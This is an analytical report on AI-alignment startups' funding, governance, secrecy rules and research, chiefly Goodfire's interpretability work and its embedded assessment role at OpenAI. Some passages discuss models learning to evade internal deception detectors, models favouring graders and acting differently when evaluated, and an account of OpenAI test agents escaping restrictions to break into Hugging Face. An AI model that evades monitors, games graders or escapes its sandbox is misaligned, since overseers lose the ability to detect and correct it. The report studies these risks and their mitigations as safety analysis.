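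Conjecture's investors paid for the 2022 autoencoder report, donors supported Apollo while Sharkey developed parameter decomposition, and Goodfire's investors have paid for the work since. The research continued because Sharkey could publish his methods and take his knowledge to a new employer. Conjecture had no claim on the later work, and Goodfire may have none on what its own researchers do if they leave.

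### Why Ember closed

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its older posts that it had deprecated the autoencoder demonstration and the API. Goodfire did not give a reason in the notice. In August 2025 Mehta had reported that the amount of text Ember processed was nearly tripling every month and that hundreds of researchers used it.

Ember's prices suggest one reason. It charged $1.90 per million tokens, or short pieces of text, that the larger Llama model processed, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the larger model at that limit every minute of the year would have paid about $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed 20 such customers to earn $1 million. It may have raised the limit for some of them, but projects staffed by its own researchers brought in far more. Each can easily cost a customer more than $1 million, according to The Cognitive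 Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In April 2025, Goodfire was already earning money by sending teams to clients.

Ember was also tied to particular models. A sparse autoencoder works only with the model whose activity it was trained on, so Goodfire had to train and label a new one for every model it added. Ho had noticed in 2024 that customers liked to switch quickly to newer models. By early 2026 the two Llama models were more than a year old, and a customer who wanted a better model would have had to give up Ember's features.

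The technical case for autoencoders had weakened too. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team, which McGrath had helped to start, reported disappointing results on practical tasks and made autoencoder research a lower priority. Goodfire still used an autoencoder successfully for Rakuten, but had to train it specially for that project. By then the company was using the name Ember for both the public service and the wider set of tools its staff used on customers' models. Goodfire therefore lost little paid work when it closed the public service. Researchers who had relied on it could still download the Llama autoencoders, but had to find their own computers to run them.

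## Goodfire in 2026: a billion-dollar valuation and work for OpenAI

In February 2026 Goodfire closed Ember and raised a $150 million Series B at a $1.25 billion valuation. It announced the round, led by B Capital, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing and Juniper invested again, and new investors included Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Goodfire did not name Anthropic as an investor, though its list ended with "others".

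The round was six times the size of the current median Series B. If the valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors bought 12% of the company, the median share for that stage, so the round was large because the valuation was high. For a tenfold return, the new investors need the company to be worth $12.5 billion, and more once their stake is diluted.

In place of Ember, Goodfire described a "model design environment", a platform that its researchers use in their own work and in joint projects with customers. It had stopped seeking thousands of developers and was looking for "a few select design partners" who wanted custom models. It named Microsoft, Arc and Mayo as organisations it had worked with. The platform's two main uses are intentional design, which is Goodfire's term for using interpretability to shape and monitor a model's behaviour, and extracting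 scientific knowledge from models that have learned things people don't know.

### How a signal from inside a model can guide training

Ember's customers adjusted a finished model while it was running. With intentional design, Goodfire wants to change the model itself by using what it knows about the model's internals to guide training. Goodfire complains that developers now feed a model large amounts of data and watch a few overall measurements, mostly without knowing what changes inside the model or why. It wants to give the model more detailed feedback, including which parts of an answer were right or wrong.

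Its main example uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well. Usually a person, a test or another model scores the finished text, but a developer can also base part of the score on the model's internal activity.

Suppose a developer collects answers that people have already checked and trains a probe on them, like the one Goodfire built for Rakuten. The probe reads the model's activity and estimates the probability p that a statement is false. The developer can then define the reward as

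R = U − λp

where U measures how useful the answer seems and λ sets how much the probe's estimate counts.

Suppose a user asks when an obscure poet was born. One answer confidently gives an invented year. It looks useful, so U is 0.9, but the probe's estimate of the chance of a falsehood, p, is 0.8. Another answer says that the model doesn't know the year, and has a U of 0.6 and a p of 0.05. If λ is zero, the invented year scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.6. If λ is 0.5, the invented year scores 0.5 and the honest answer scores 0.575, so training favours honesty.

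Running a probe also takes much less work than checking every statement against reliable sources, because the probe reads internal activity that the model produces anyway. It can read that activity at each word, so it can show where in a long answer the errors are.

Goodfire halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability in reinforcement learning. This is more promising than Ember's steering, which usually made Llama less accurate. The value of the result depends on whether the model still gives nearly all of its correct answers. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 falsely could also halve its hallucinations by refusing to answer half the questions at random, but it would then give only 30 correct answers.

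### Can a model learn to get past the detector?

The main objection to intentional design is that it may make the detector unreliable. Alignment researchers value interpretability largely because it gives them evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. If a model describes its plans misleadingly, a researcher who can read its internal activity may still find out. But once developers reward a model for not triggering a detector, training favours any change that has that effect. The model may stop behaving badly, or it may go on behaving badly while its activity takes a form that the detector misses, even if it doesn't intend to evade detection.

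Suppose a model makes 100 false statements in a test and the detector flags 80 of them. After training, the detector flags 40. The model may now make only 50 false statements, of which the detector still catches 80%, or it may still make 100, of which the detector catches only 40%. The detector's count is the same in both cases, so the developer has to check the statements in some other way.

People can check for hallucinations by looking up facts such as a poet's date of birth. They have no comparable way to check whether a model is hiding an aim from them, and an internal detector might be the best evidence they have. Success with hallucinations is therefore weak support for using the same approach against deception, where a mistake would matter most and be hardest to notice.

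Research on how models respond to scoring gives some support to the objection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' requests or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. The same research programme found that models behave differently when they are aware they are being evaluated. Ought had warned in 2022 that training on a score would eventually reward misleading the evaluator.

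These findings are about graders in general, so they don't show how easily a model could evade a detector that reads its internal activity. Evasion might be hard if the model needs the same activity for its ordinary work. But a simple probe measures only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the model could encode the same information in many others.

Developers can reduce the risk in several ways:

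- They can keep some detectors out of training and use them only as a check. If the training detector goes quiet while the others still respond, the model has probably learned to evade it.
- They can run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's answers. Training then cannot alter the activity that the detector reads, although the new model may still find wording that gets past it.
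- They can change the training data instead of rewarding the model for a low reading. Goodfire published work of this kind in June 2026 under the title *Predictive Data Debugging*, on finding out and shaping what a model will learn before training starts.

None of these eliminates the problem. A developer who keeps changing the training until the reserved detectors stop flagging the model is in effect selecting a model that evades them too.

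Goodfire has a commercial reason to take this seriously, because it offers both interpretable training and monitors for models in use. If a customer used the same detector for both, it would be monitoring the model with a detector the model had been trained to satisfy. Using separate detectors would cost more, since Goodfire would have to build and test two for the same behaviour.

### A new sign of Alzheimer's disease

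Goodfire's scientific work does not have this problem, because nobody trains the model to satisfy the researchers who study it. In an earlier study, McGrath and his colleagues extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to a grandmaster, showing that people can learn from a model in this way.

Goodfire announced a medical discovery along with its Series B. The company Prima Mente had built a large model of epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire examined the model and identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes.

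A biomarker can be more useful than the model that revealed it. Doctors have little reason to trust a prediction nobody can explain, and researchers can't learn much from one. Once researchers know which signs the model relied on, they can measure those signs directly, look for them in patients from other hospitals and perhaps develop a simpler test. They can also check whether the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the patients' age, and Goodfire offers to help its partners remove such errors.

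Science is an attractive market for an interpretability company. A medical firm can test a proposed biomarker on new patients, whereas the buyer of a deception detector may never know whether it works. The medical firm would also pay for the discovery even if it had no interest in alignment. Leap Labs had dropped most of its original plans in order to enter this market. Goodfire kept its work on language models, but made scientific discovery one of its platform's two main purposes and called interpretability "the core toolkit for digital biology".

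Some of the benefit may go to alignment research, because a biomarker gives researchers an unusually good test of whether they have understood a model. But as with Leap's models, the methods may not carry over to language models. A model of epigenetic data has no aims to conceal. Goodfire could become very good at reading such models and still be unable to tell whether a language model is deceiving its developers, and an investor who needs the company to be worth $12.5 billion would have no particular reason to object.

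### "Neural networks are already clean"

Goodfire attracted far more attention with an essay about interpretability, published in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misunderstood the networks they were studying. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

He was criticising the idea of superposition, which holds that neural networks pack unrelated features into shared neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate those features. Famous evidence for superposition came from a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

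Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on the design of InceptionV1 and on weak tools. He and his colleagues could at first interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Later improvements in network design, made for other reasons, raised the proportion to 99–100% without changing the model's size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, they can study a network directly, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders, including Goodfire's, was a detour.

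A companion post from Goodfire gave evidence from language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that in models that send each piece of text through only some of their parts, researchers could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activity and raise the prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that only a small proportion of the neurons contributes much to each prediction, which would make the network easier to understand.

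One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, *Media Monitor* reports. His figure and Cammarata's claim can both be right, because researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections produce a decision.

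testingthewaters, who admired the work, pointed out that outsiders don't know whether it applies to frontier developers' models, because the developers keep their designs private. To find out, Goodfire would need access to one of those models.

### The breaches and OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

OpenAI had an urgent reason to want such research. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing got around their restrictions, regained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026), which is critical of OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

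METR had to infer that motive. Researchers who can read a model's internal activity might hope to test the explanation more directly. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published on 16 November, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the breaches, according to the article. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

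According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. "Valuable" could mean useful or worth more money, and Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives. The two are hard to separate because an independent Goodfire can work with OpenAI's competitors, which might make it more useful to alignment and also bring in more customers. Some of those competitors would probably have stopped sharing their models with Goodfire if OpenAI had owned it.

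At $5 billion, OpenAI would have paid four times Goodfire's valuation from nine months earlier. The Series B investors could have turned their $150 million into about $600 million, an excellent return for less than a year but well short of tenfold.

The talks are the best evidence so far that a frontier developer would consider buying an alignment company for its research. OpenAI had bought Promptfoo for software that many businesses already used. Goodfire had closed its public product, so OpenAI would have been paying mainly for its researchers, their methods and the platform they use. A similar market, for unfinished drugs, has kept investors interested in biotechnology.

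The comparison has limits. OpenAI made its offer after its own systems had caused a serious and very public incident, and it might have offered much less a year earlier. Few other alignment companies have anyone with Cammarata's or McGrath's reputation. The talks give investors in those companies some encouragement, but one offer that ended without a sale does not show that there is a market for alignment companies.

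### Goodfire's researchers move into OpenAI

On the day The Information reported the talks, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of four organisations working inside the company as "embedded assessors". Anthropic had said it would let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and in September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the programme is meant to independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

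The other three assessors have questions to answer about OpenAI's models or its tests:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
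- Transluce is spending six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. According to the passage of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds, but OpenAI can redact confidential information.

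The assessors can get access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and to the data used to train it. This access may be the most valuable part of the arrangement for Goodfire. If an agent started searching for the code that grades its work, researchers could compare the activity inside the last checkpoint that didn't do this with the activity inside the first that did, then look for the training tasks that had rewarded the behaviour. Someone who tests only the finished model can observe the behaviour, but would find it much harder to learn how it developed.

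Goodfire had spent the year preparing for customers of this size. In February it published a method for recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model, and in May it announced a data security certification. In June, according to the list of posts on its site, it published research on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, which developers need to know if they want to trust their own safety tests.

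Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, made a similar complaint about the whole programme. He said embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

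Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

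Narrow access harms Goodfire's task less than Apollo's, because a team helping to debug a training run can do useful work on whatever part OpenAI shares. If OpenAI decides where a team can look, and that team is supposed to tell the public whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, it may miss the most important problem.

### Can Goodfire assess OpenAI independently?

Goodfire has financial ties to both OpenAI and its main competitor, Anthropic, which bought shares in Goodfire in a 2025 funding round. The size of Anthropic's stake is not public. Menlo, which runs a fund jointly with Anthropic, has had a partner on Goodfire's board since the same round. Goodfire's researchers will now study OpenAI's unreleased models and may learn how OpenAI trains them. OpenAI has to trust that none of this information reaches Anthropic. If Goodfire publishes criticism of OpenAI, readers may also wonder whether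 it was trying to help Anthropic.

Goodfire has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying the company at four times its last valuation and could make another offer. Even without one, OpenAI could become one of Goodfire's most important customers, and a harsh public report might put that at risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays for the present work, but the prospect of future business could influence Goodfire either way.

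These interests are opposed, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Anthropic gains little from any single finding about a competitor's training run, while OpenAI decides what access Goodfire gets and whether the work continues.

The work itself creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Goodfire helps OpenAI improve its training runs, so if Goodfire later reports that a model is well aligned, it will partly be judging its own work, like accountants auditing a company whose books they helped to prepare. Goodfire also uses its own platform, which it wants to sell to others. Reporting that the platform had revealed a serious problem and helped to fix it would greatly help sales. Goodfire would have much less reason to publicise a finding that interpretability had revealed little, even though that would be just as important to alignment researchers.

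OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Disclosure lets readers take an interest into account, and a cooling-off period usually stops people from moving too quickly between an assessor and the company it assessed. These rules work best for individuals, but Goodfire's larger conflicts belong to the company itself. A comparable safeguard would bar OpenAI from buying or investing in Goodfire for some time after the assessment.

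How much Goodfire's ties to OpenAI matter depends on how people use its results. If OpenAI's researchers use them to find and repair faults, the ties may do little damage, because the researchers can test each suggestion themselves and have their own reasons to want it to work. But if OpenAI cites Goodfire's work as independent evidence that a model is safe, governments and the public can't test it themselves. They will have to rely on the judgment of a company that helped train the model and might one day belong to OpenAI.

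## What the investors expected and what control they held

Conjecture, Elicit and Goodfire have raised money from wealthy individuals, funds set up to make AI safer, and general venture funds. Goodfire has also raised money from Anthropic, which, unlike most investors in alignment companies, develops frontier models itself. Few of these investors have explained at length why they invested, and those who did were also advertising a company they partly owned.

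### What they said they wanted

Wealthy individuals have said the least about what they expected. Conjecture and Elicit named several of them but published no statements from them. Elicit described its individual backers, who included co-founders of GitHub and Dropbox, as having expertise in AI, alignment, startups and research, but that expertise doesn't show that they wanted to fund alignment work. People who invest their own money can accept a poor return for a cause they care about, but nothing public shows that these investors meant to.

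Juniper Ventures, which has backed Goodfire since its seed round, comes closest to investing for the sake of safety. According to DNV, a company that sets safety standards for industry, Juniper invests only in AI assurance, meaning technology that helps keep AI secure and trustworthy. Nick Fitz, a managing partner at Juniper, says in NFX's *Investing Profile* that he aims to make AI "safe, secure and beneficial for humanity". But assurance covers much more than alignment. MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, which invites founders to apply for the firm's mentoring, lists energy, networking hardware and authentication alongside interpretability. Of the first three companies in Juniper's second fund, only Apollo Research studies alignment. The others verify the identity of people and AI agents, and build private AI systems for sensitive data.

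Juniper also has its own investors, including DNV, which committed $2.5 million to the second fund. DNV's venture director called assurance essential to "unlocking AI's full potential" in dangerous industries. If Juniper's companies made the world safer but lost money, Juniper might struggle to raise a third fund. Its purpose limits which companies it considers, but it probably still needs some of the companies it funds to become very valuable.

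Fifty Years, which led the seed rounds of Elicit and Apollo, has a broader purpose. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* describes it as a fund for researchers working on the world's biggest problems, such as climate change, disease and malnutrition.

General venture funds led all three of Goodfire's rounds. A partner at each fund explained the investment in Deng's seed announcement, Goodfire's Series A announcement and Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026).

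| Round and lead investor | What the investor hoped Goodfire would provide | How Goodfire described its own aim |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, Lightspeed | A basic component that AI developers would build on | To advance understanding of AI and reduce catastrophic risks |
| Series A, Menlo | A way for businesses to understand and control their AI | To make neural networks easy to understand, design and fix |
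| Series B, B Capital | Safer and more useful models, and the knowledge inside them | To build safe and powerful AI by understanding it |

None of the three partners mentioned catastrophic risks, and by 2026 Goodfire had dropped the phrase from its standard description of itself. The investors may not have caused this. Goodfire still called alignment "nonnegotiable" when it announced the Series B, and argued that being able to see why a model fails and correct it was both what its customers wanted and what its mission required. If that is right, investors can pursue profit and reduce risk at the same time. Their statements don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

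Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, gave the fullest argument. Writing for the firm, he compared using an opaque AI model to flying in a plane without knowing how its autopilot behaves. He expected AI to be everywhere and thought people would refuse to let systems they could not understand govern their lives. This is both a safety concern and a forecast that many customers will pay for interpretability.

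Work-Bench, a smaller fund, invested in Goodfire partly because of Eric Ho. In *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, Chesley (2025) first explained that the fund had known Ho, whose previous company it had also backed, for seven years. He then discussed business customers' complaints about unreliable models. Investors who trust a founder may give him more freedom to change his plans, though they may trust him mainly to make money.

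The categories also overlap. Yan-David Erlich, the B Capital partner who explained the Series B, used to be an executive at Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI training. He said he had watched thousands of teams monitor their models without understanding them. He also sits on Apollo Research's board of advisors, so he probably cares about more than Goodfire's sales. But B Capital manages more than $9 billion, mostly for other people, who presumably expect a return whatever Erlich's own views are.

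Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his company's investment entirely in terms of safety. He called interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable, which he said was essential to developing powerful AI responsibly. Unlike a venture fund, Anthropic can use the research directly, so it could benefit even if its Goodfire shares never rose in value. Neither company has said whether Anthropic gets early access to Goodfire's findings. Early access would add little for work that Goodfire publishes promptly, but it could be valuable for methods that Goodfire keeps for customers.

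### What Elicit tells its investors

Investors' expectations also depend on what a company tells them after they invest. In April 2026, Elicit published part of an investor update as *What's going on in AI?*, which is much franker about AI risk than the company's funding announcements.

The update warns of extreme inequality, AI-supported dictatorship, new biological weapons and misaligned AI that threatens humanity's existence, and says society is not on track to deal with these dangers in time. Its median forecast is that by about 2030, leading laboratories would rather dismiss all their human researchers than all their AI systems.

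Elicit aims to help people use AI for important decisions whose results are hard to check. Its methods include breaking tasks into parts and supervising the steps, both inherited from Ought. Elicit's first two funding announcements left out this part of its mission, but the company had not abandoned it. About two weeks after announcing its seed round, Elicit named advanced process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety.

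Elicit also explains in the update that it can't begin with problems that offer little revenue, so it looks for profitable ones that resemble those it ultimately cares about. It chose health economics, in which drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost, and has agreements with about six of the 20 largest drug companies. It told investors that much of this work is persuading authorities to accept a drug, and that the field is not central to managing the arrival of powerful AI.

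Elicit's investors know that the company sees its present market partly as a route to something else. Elicit wants to expand into government and policy sooner than would seem sensible in normal times, and warned that this would take a lot of money. An investor interested only in returns might prefer that Elicit sell more to drug companies first. If Elicit's investors pay for the faster expansion before government work is profitable, that will be better evidence of their commitment than any announcement. However, Elicit chose which part of the update to publish and did not include any replies.

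### The dispute over Conjecture's backers

Outsiders disagreed about what Conjecture's investors had been told. The anonymous critics of June 2023 thought many of its backers had little interest in alignment. The commenter who had defended Conjecture's research asked how they knew, though he had not spoken to the investors either. Current or former staff had told him that Leahy was direct about wanting to prevent a catastrophe and that every investor knew what it was paying for. He added that people who invest their own money are often influenced by their beliefs as well as by likely returns.

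Rohin Shah did not think the staff's account was enough to overturn the usual assumption that venture investors want profit. The critics agreed. They thought these investors were more interested in Conjecture's profits than in its effect on safety, but did not consider them worse than other investors.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* and the discussion below it report that Nat Friedman, one of Conjecture's named backers, had publicly expressed scepticism about AI safety. He also strongly favoured open-source software, which fitted poorly with Conjecture's policy of keeping dangerous findings secret. He had sponsored EleutherAI, Leahy's earlier project, which released its models publicly.

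Several sources had also told the critics that Conjecture presented a more product-focused plan to venture investors than to donors in the effective altruism movement. Some of these sources had spoken to investors, and others to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. One experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety. The critics did not claim that Leahy had hidden the safety work, and accepted that he might have been more open with some investors than others. The commenter replied that his sources contradicted theirs and that he could not say who was right.

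Both accounts could be largely true. An investor can understand that a founder wants to prevent a catastrophe and still buy shares only because they might become valuable. Shah's assumption is also more likely to be right about a fund, which has to earn money for its own investors, than about the individuals Conjecture named.

The presentations Conjecture gave to each investor and the investment agreements are not public, so it is unclear what the company promised, or whether investors accepted years of research without a product or kept the power to stop it. The most useful evidence would be what investors did when alignment and profit conflicted, but there is no public record of, for instance, whether they offered more money after Conjecture adopted cognitive emulation, a slower way to build AI than its competitors used. Leahy campaigned for years for restrictions that could have hurt other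 AI investments, apparently without public objections from his backers, but they may have stayed quiet because they lacked the votes to stop him.

### Who could outvote whom?

The critics believed that the founders held most of Conjecture's voting shares and that venture investors owned about a third of the company. Under British company law, shareholders can remove a director with a simple majority of the votes cast, but they need 75% to change the company's basic rules, called its articles. If votes matched ownership, the investors together could have blocked changes to the articles but could not have removed Leahy.

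The critics worried about the founders' control as well as the investors' motives. They proposed "springing governance", under which control of the voting shares would pass to a board of outside advisers when a set event occurred, such as a sign that artificial general intelligence was close or total investment rising above a certain sum. The shareholders would keep their financial claims but lose their votes.

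A sum of money is a clear trigger, whereas founders and advisers could argue for months about whether general intelligence was close. The founders would also have given up more than the investors, who were already in the minority. But with only two-thirds of the votes, the founders would have needed some investors' support to write the rule into the articles, though they could have promised their own votes by contract without that support. One commenter doubted that replacing those in control at a set valuation would make the company any more reliable, and asked the critics to justify the claim.

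The critics considered OpenAI a better model because a nonprofit controlled it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. Outside advisers at Conjecture could have faced the same problem, since they would have had the votes but not the money or the staff's loyalty.

Later records complicate the critics' account of who owned Conjecture. In January 2026 Endole, a site that summarises British company records, listed one shareholder and one officer for Conjecture Ltd. It named Leahy as a director and the only person with significant control, which usually means owning more than a quarter of the shares or votes. A single shareholder is hard to reconcile with several investors directly owning a third of the company. The investors might have held shares in a parent company,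 held rights to receive shares later, or given up their stake, or the listing might be incomplete. Leahy had no fellow director at Conjecture Ltd to outvote him, though any parent company could have had its own board.

Elicit and Goodfire have disclosed less about votes. Goodfire's backers have publicly identified only one investor, Das of Menlo, as a director, though B Capital may also have received a seat for leading the Series B. Elicit's funding announcements name no directors, and it is unclear whether Spark Capital or Footwork, which led its Series A, has a seat.

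Elicit has one unusual shareholder, the nonprofit Ought. Ought's board said in 2023 that Elicit would share the nonprofit's mission of using machine learning to help people find good answers to hard questions. Ought could sue if Elicit's directors ignored the company's stated purpose, provided that Elicit is a Delaware company and Ought still owns at least 2% of it. But Ought would also gain from a higher share price.

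Two companies founded later planned more specific protections. Apollo Research reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. The board had three seats in January 2026. These directors would hold a third of the seats at that size and at six, so they could decide a vote only when the other directors disagreed.

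Luthien gave its founders shares with seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. The extra votes protect the founders from investors, but would not protect the mission if the founders changed their minds about it. Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a director to guard the mission, but the company postponed filling the seat and set no deadline.

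### Why the next investor can matter more than the first

Early investors keep their shares when a company raises more money, but they may lose influence faster than their percentage falls. Goodfire has not published a full breakdown of its ownership. Suppose it sold the median 18% in each of its first two rounds and, as its valuation implies, 12% in its third, the Series B. The seed investors would still own about 13%, slightly more than the Series B investors. The founders and staff would own about 59%.

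Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds, with $150 million coming from the Series B and only $7 million from the seed round. By the time a company needs a larger round, it has usually spent much of the earlier money. The new lead investor can ask for a board seat, a veto or the right to be repaid before other shareholders if the company is sold. Existing investors may have the right to refuse these terms, but refusing could leave the company without cash. Founders know this and may adjust their plans to suit the next investor long before they meet one.

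Juniper shows how small a sympathetic investor's stake can become. According to NFX, Fitz typically invests $500,000, or one three-hundredth of Goodfire's Series B. If Juniper put that much into the seed round, then on the same assumptions it bought about 1.3% of Goodfire, and later rounds reduced this to about 0.9%. That stake would be worth about $11.6 million at the Series B valuation, roughly 23 times the investment, but it would be too small for Juniper to sue alone over Goodfire's public purpose if the company is registered in Delaware. Juniper invested again in the Series B, so its actual stake may be larger.

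Goodfire's lead investors changed gradually. Lightspeed led the seed round, and Menlo took part in it before leading the Series A. B Capital joined the Series A and led the next round. Each new lead had therefore owned shares and watched the company for several months, and the earlier leads invested again. An early investor can also influence later ones by recommending a company to them. Menlo presented Anthropic's investment as a sign of confidence in Goodfire.

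Goodfire did not name Anthropic among its Series B investors, but Anthropic may still have invested. Goodfire's Series A list was also incomplete, and Chesley's announcement named two more investors, Metaplanet and Halcyon Ventures. If Anthropic did not invest again, the new shares reduced its percentage stake, but it may have kept any rights it negotiated in 2025.

Elicit will depend on new investors in the same way if it needs another large round. Its present backers have read that drug companies are only a first step towards helping governments manage powerful AI. A new lead investor may be persuaded more by the six or so drug companies than by that goal, and could make its money conditional on Elicit finding more of them.

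## What the companies publish and what they withhold

An alignment laboratory helps the rest of the field mainly through what it publishes. But a company's shares are worth more if it has something competitors can't copy, so a laboratory that has sold shares has a financial reason to keep some of its work private, and it may have other reasons too.

One reason to withhold a finding is that publishing it could be dangerous. A team studying how networks learn might find a way to train them in half the time, which would help anyone building more powerful AI. Researchers call such a finding an infohazard, meaning information whose spread could cause harm. A company may also have promised a client confidentiality. Goodfire could not reasonably publish messages from Rakuten's users, for example, even if other researchers would find them useful.

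A company's reason for withholding research affects who can judge the decision and how long the reason lasts. Outside safety researchers can give a useful opinion on whether a finding is dangerous, but only the client can release a company from a promise of confidentiality. A company that drops a product may no longer have a commercial reason to hide how the product worked, but any danger from publishing the method remains.

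Outsiders often can't tell why a company has withheld its work, since they see only that nothing was published. Safety and commercial reasons can also overlap. A faster way to train networks is a standard example of an infohazard and one of the most valuable things an AI company can own. Conjecture published the full method behind its sparse autoencoders but kept the code proprietary. The word "proprietary" suggests a commercial motive, but Conjecture's own rules list code that trains networks faster as their first example of dangerous information. A company with weak results can also say nothing and let people assume it is being careful.

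A company could state its reason whenever it withheld something, but announcing that a line of research has produced something dangerous shows competitors where to look.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a set of rules for its staff, on 29 July 2022, less than four months after its launch. The policy applies only to information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, not to facts that would merely embarrass the company.

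Three of Conjecture's five examples were code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The other two were letting outsiders learn that Conjecture was using a published technique to speed up training, or that it was interested in using one. Competitors could already read about the technique, but Conjecture's interest might persuade them that it was worth trying.

Staff had to give every project one of three levels:

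- **Secret.** Only people on a written list may know about the project. The list can include people outside the company.
- **Private.** Members of certain groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and Redwood Research together. Nobody may publish the information or post it on a forum.
- **Public.** Anyone may know, though staff should still use discretion.

Each secret or private project had an access document, which recorded who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. People on a secret project could tell colleagues only that they were doing secret work. Ideally, nobody else would know how many secret projects there were. Staff were to discuss secret and private work aloud where possible, because written messages leave copies.

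Leahy, the chief executive, was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Alfour was next in line for the role, followed by Black.

When a project began, Leahy and the project leader chose its level of secrecy. They considered what the project covered, what people had already written about it, who knew about it and who needed to know. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the case was too complicated to accept at once. Projects that might conceivably make AI more capable were to start out secret.

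Opening a project up took more agreement:

1. To move it from secret to private, Leahy and everyone on the project had to consent.
2. To move it from private to public, everyone on the project had to consent, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Conjecture was considering Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all alignment researchers, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

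Making a project secret after it had started was simpler. Whoever wanted the change had to convince Leahy and, in most cases, the project's leader. Conjecture told staff to assume that anything already public would stay public.

Leahy also had final authority over who could learn a secret. Project members could propose a new person, and he settled any disagreement. He could veto even a unanimous choice, although Conjecture expected him to do so only if he knew something the others didn't.

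Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated these rules. It would dismiss anyone, including senior leaders, who deliberately broke the rules, but promised to be lenient about mistakes. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and would have to be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, Alfour would decide.

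### The case for the rules

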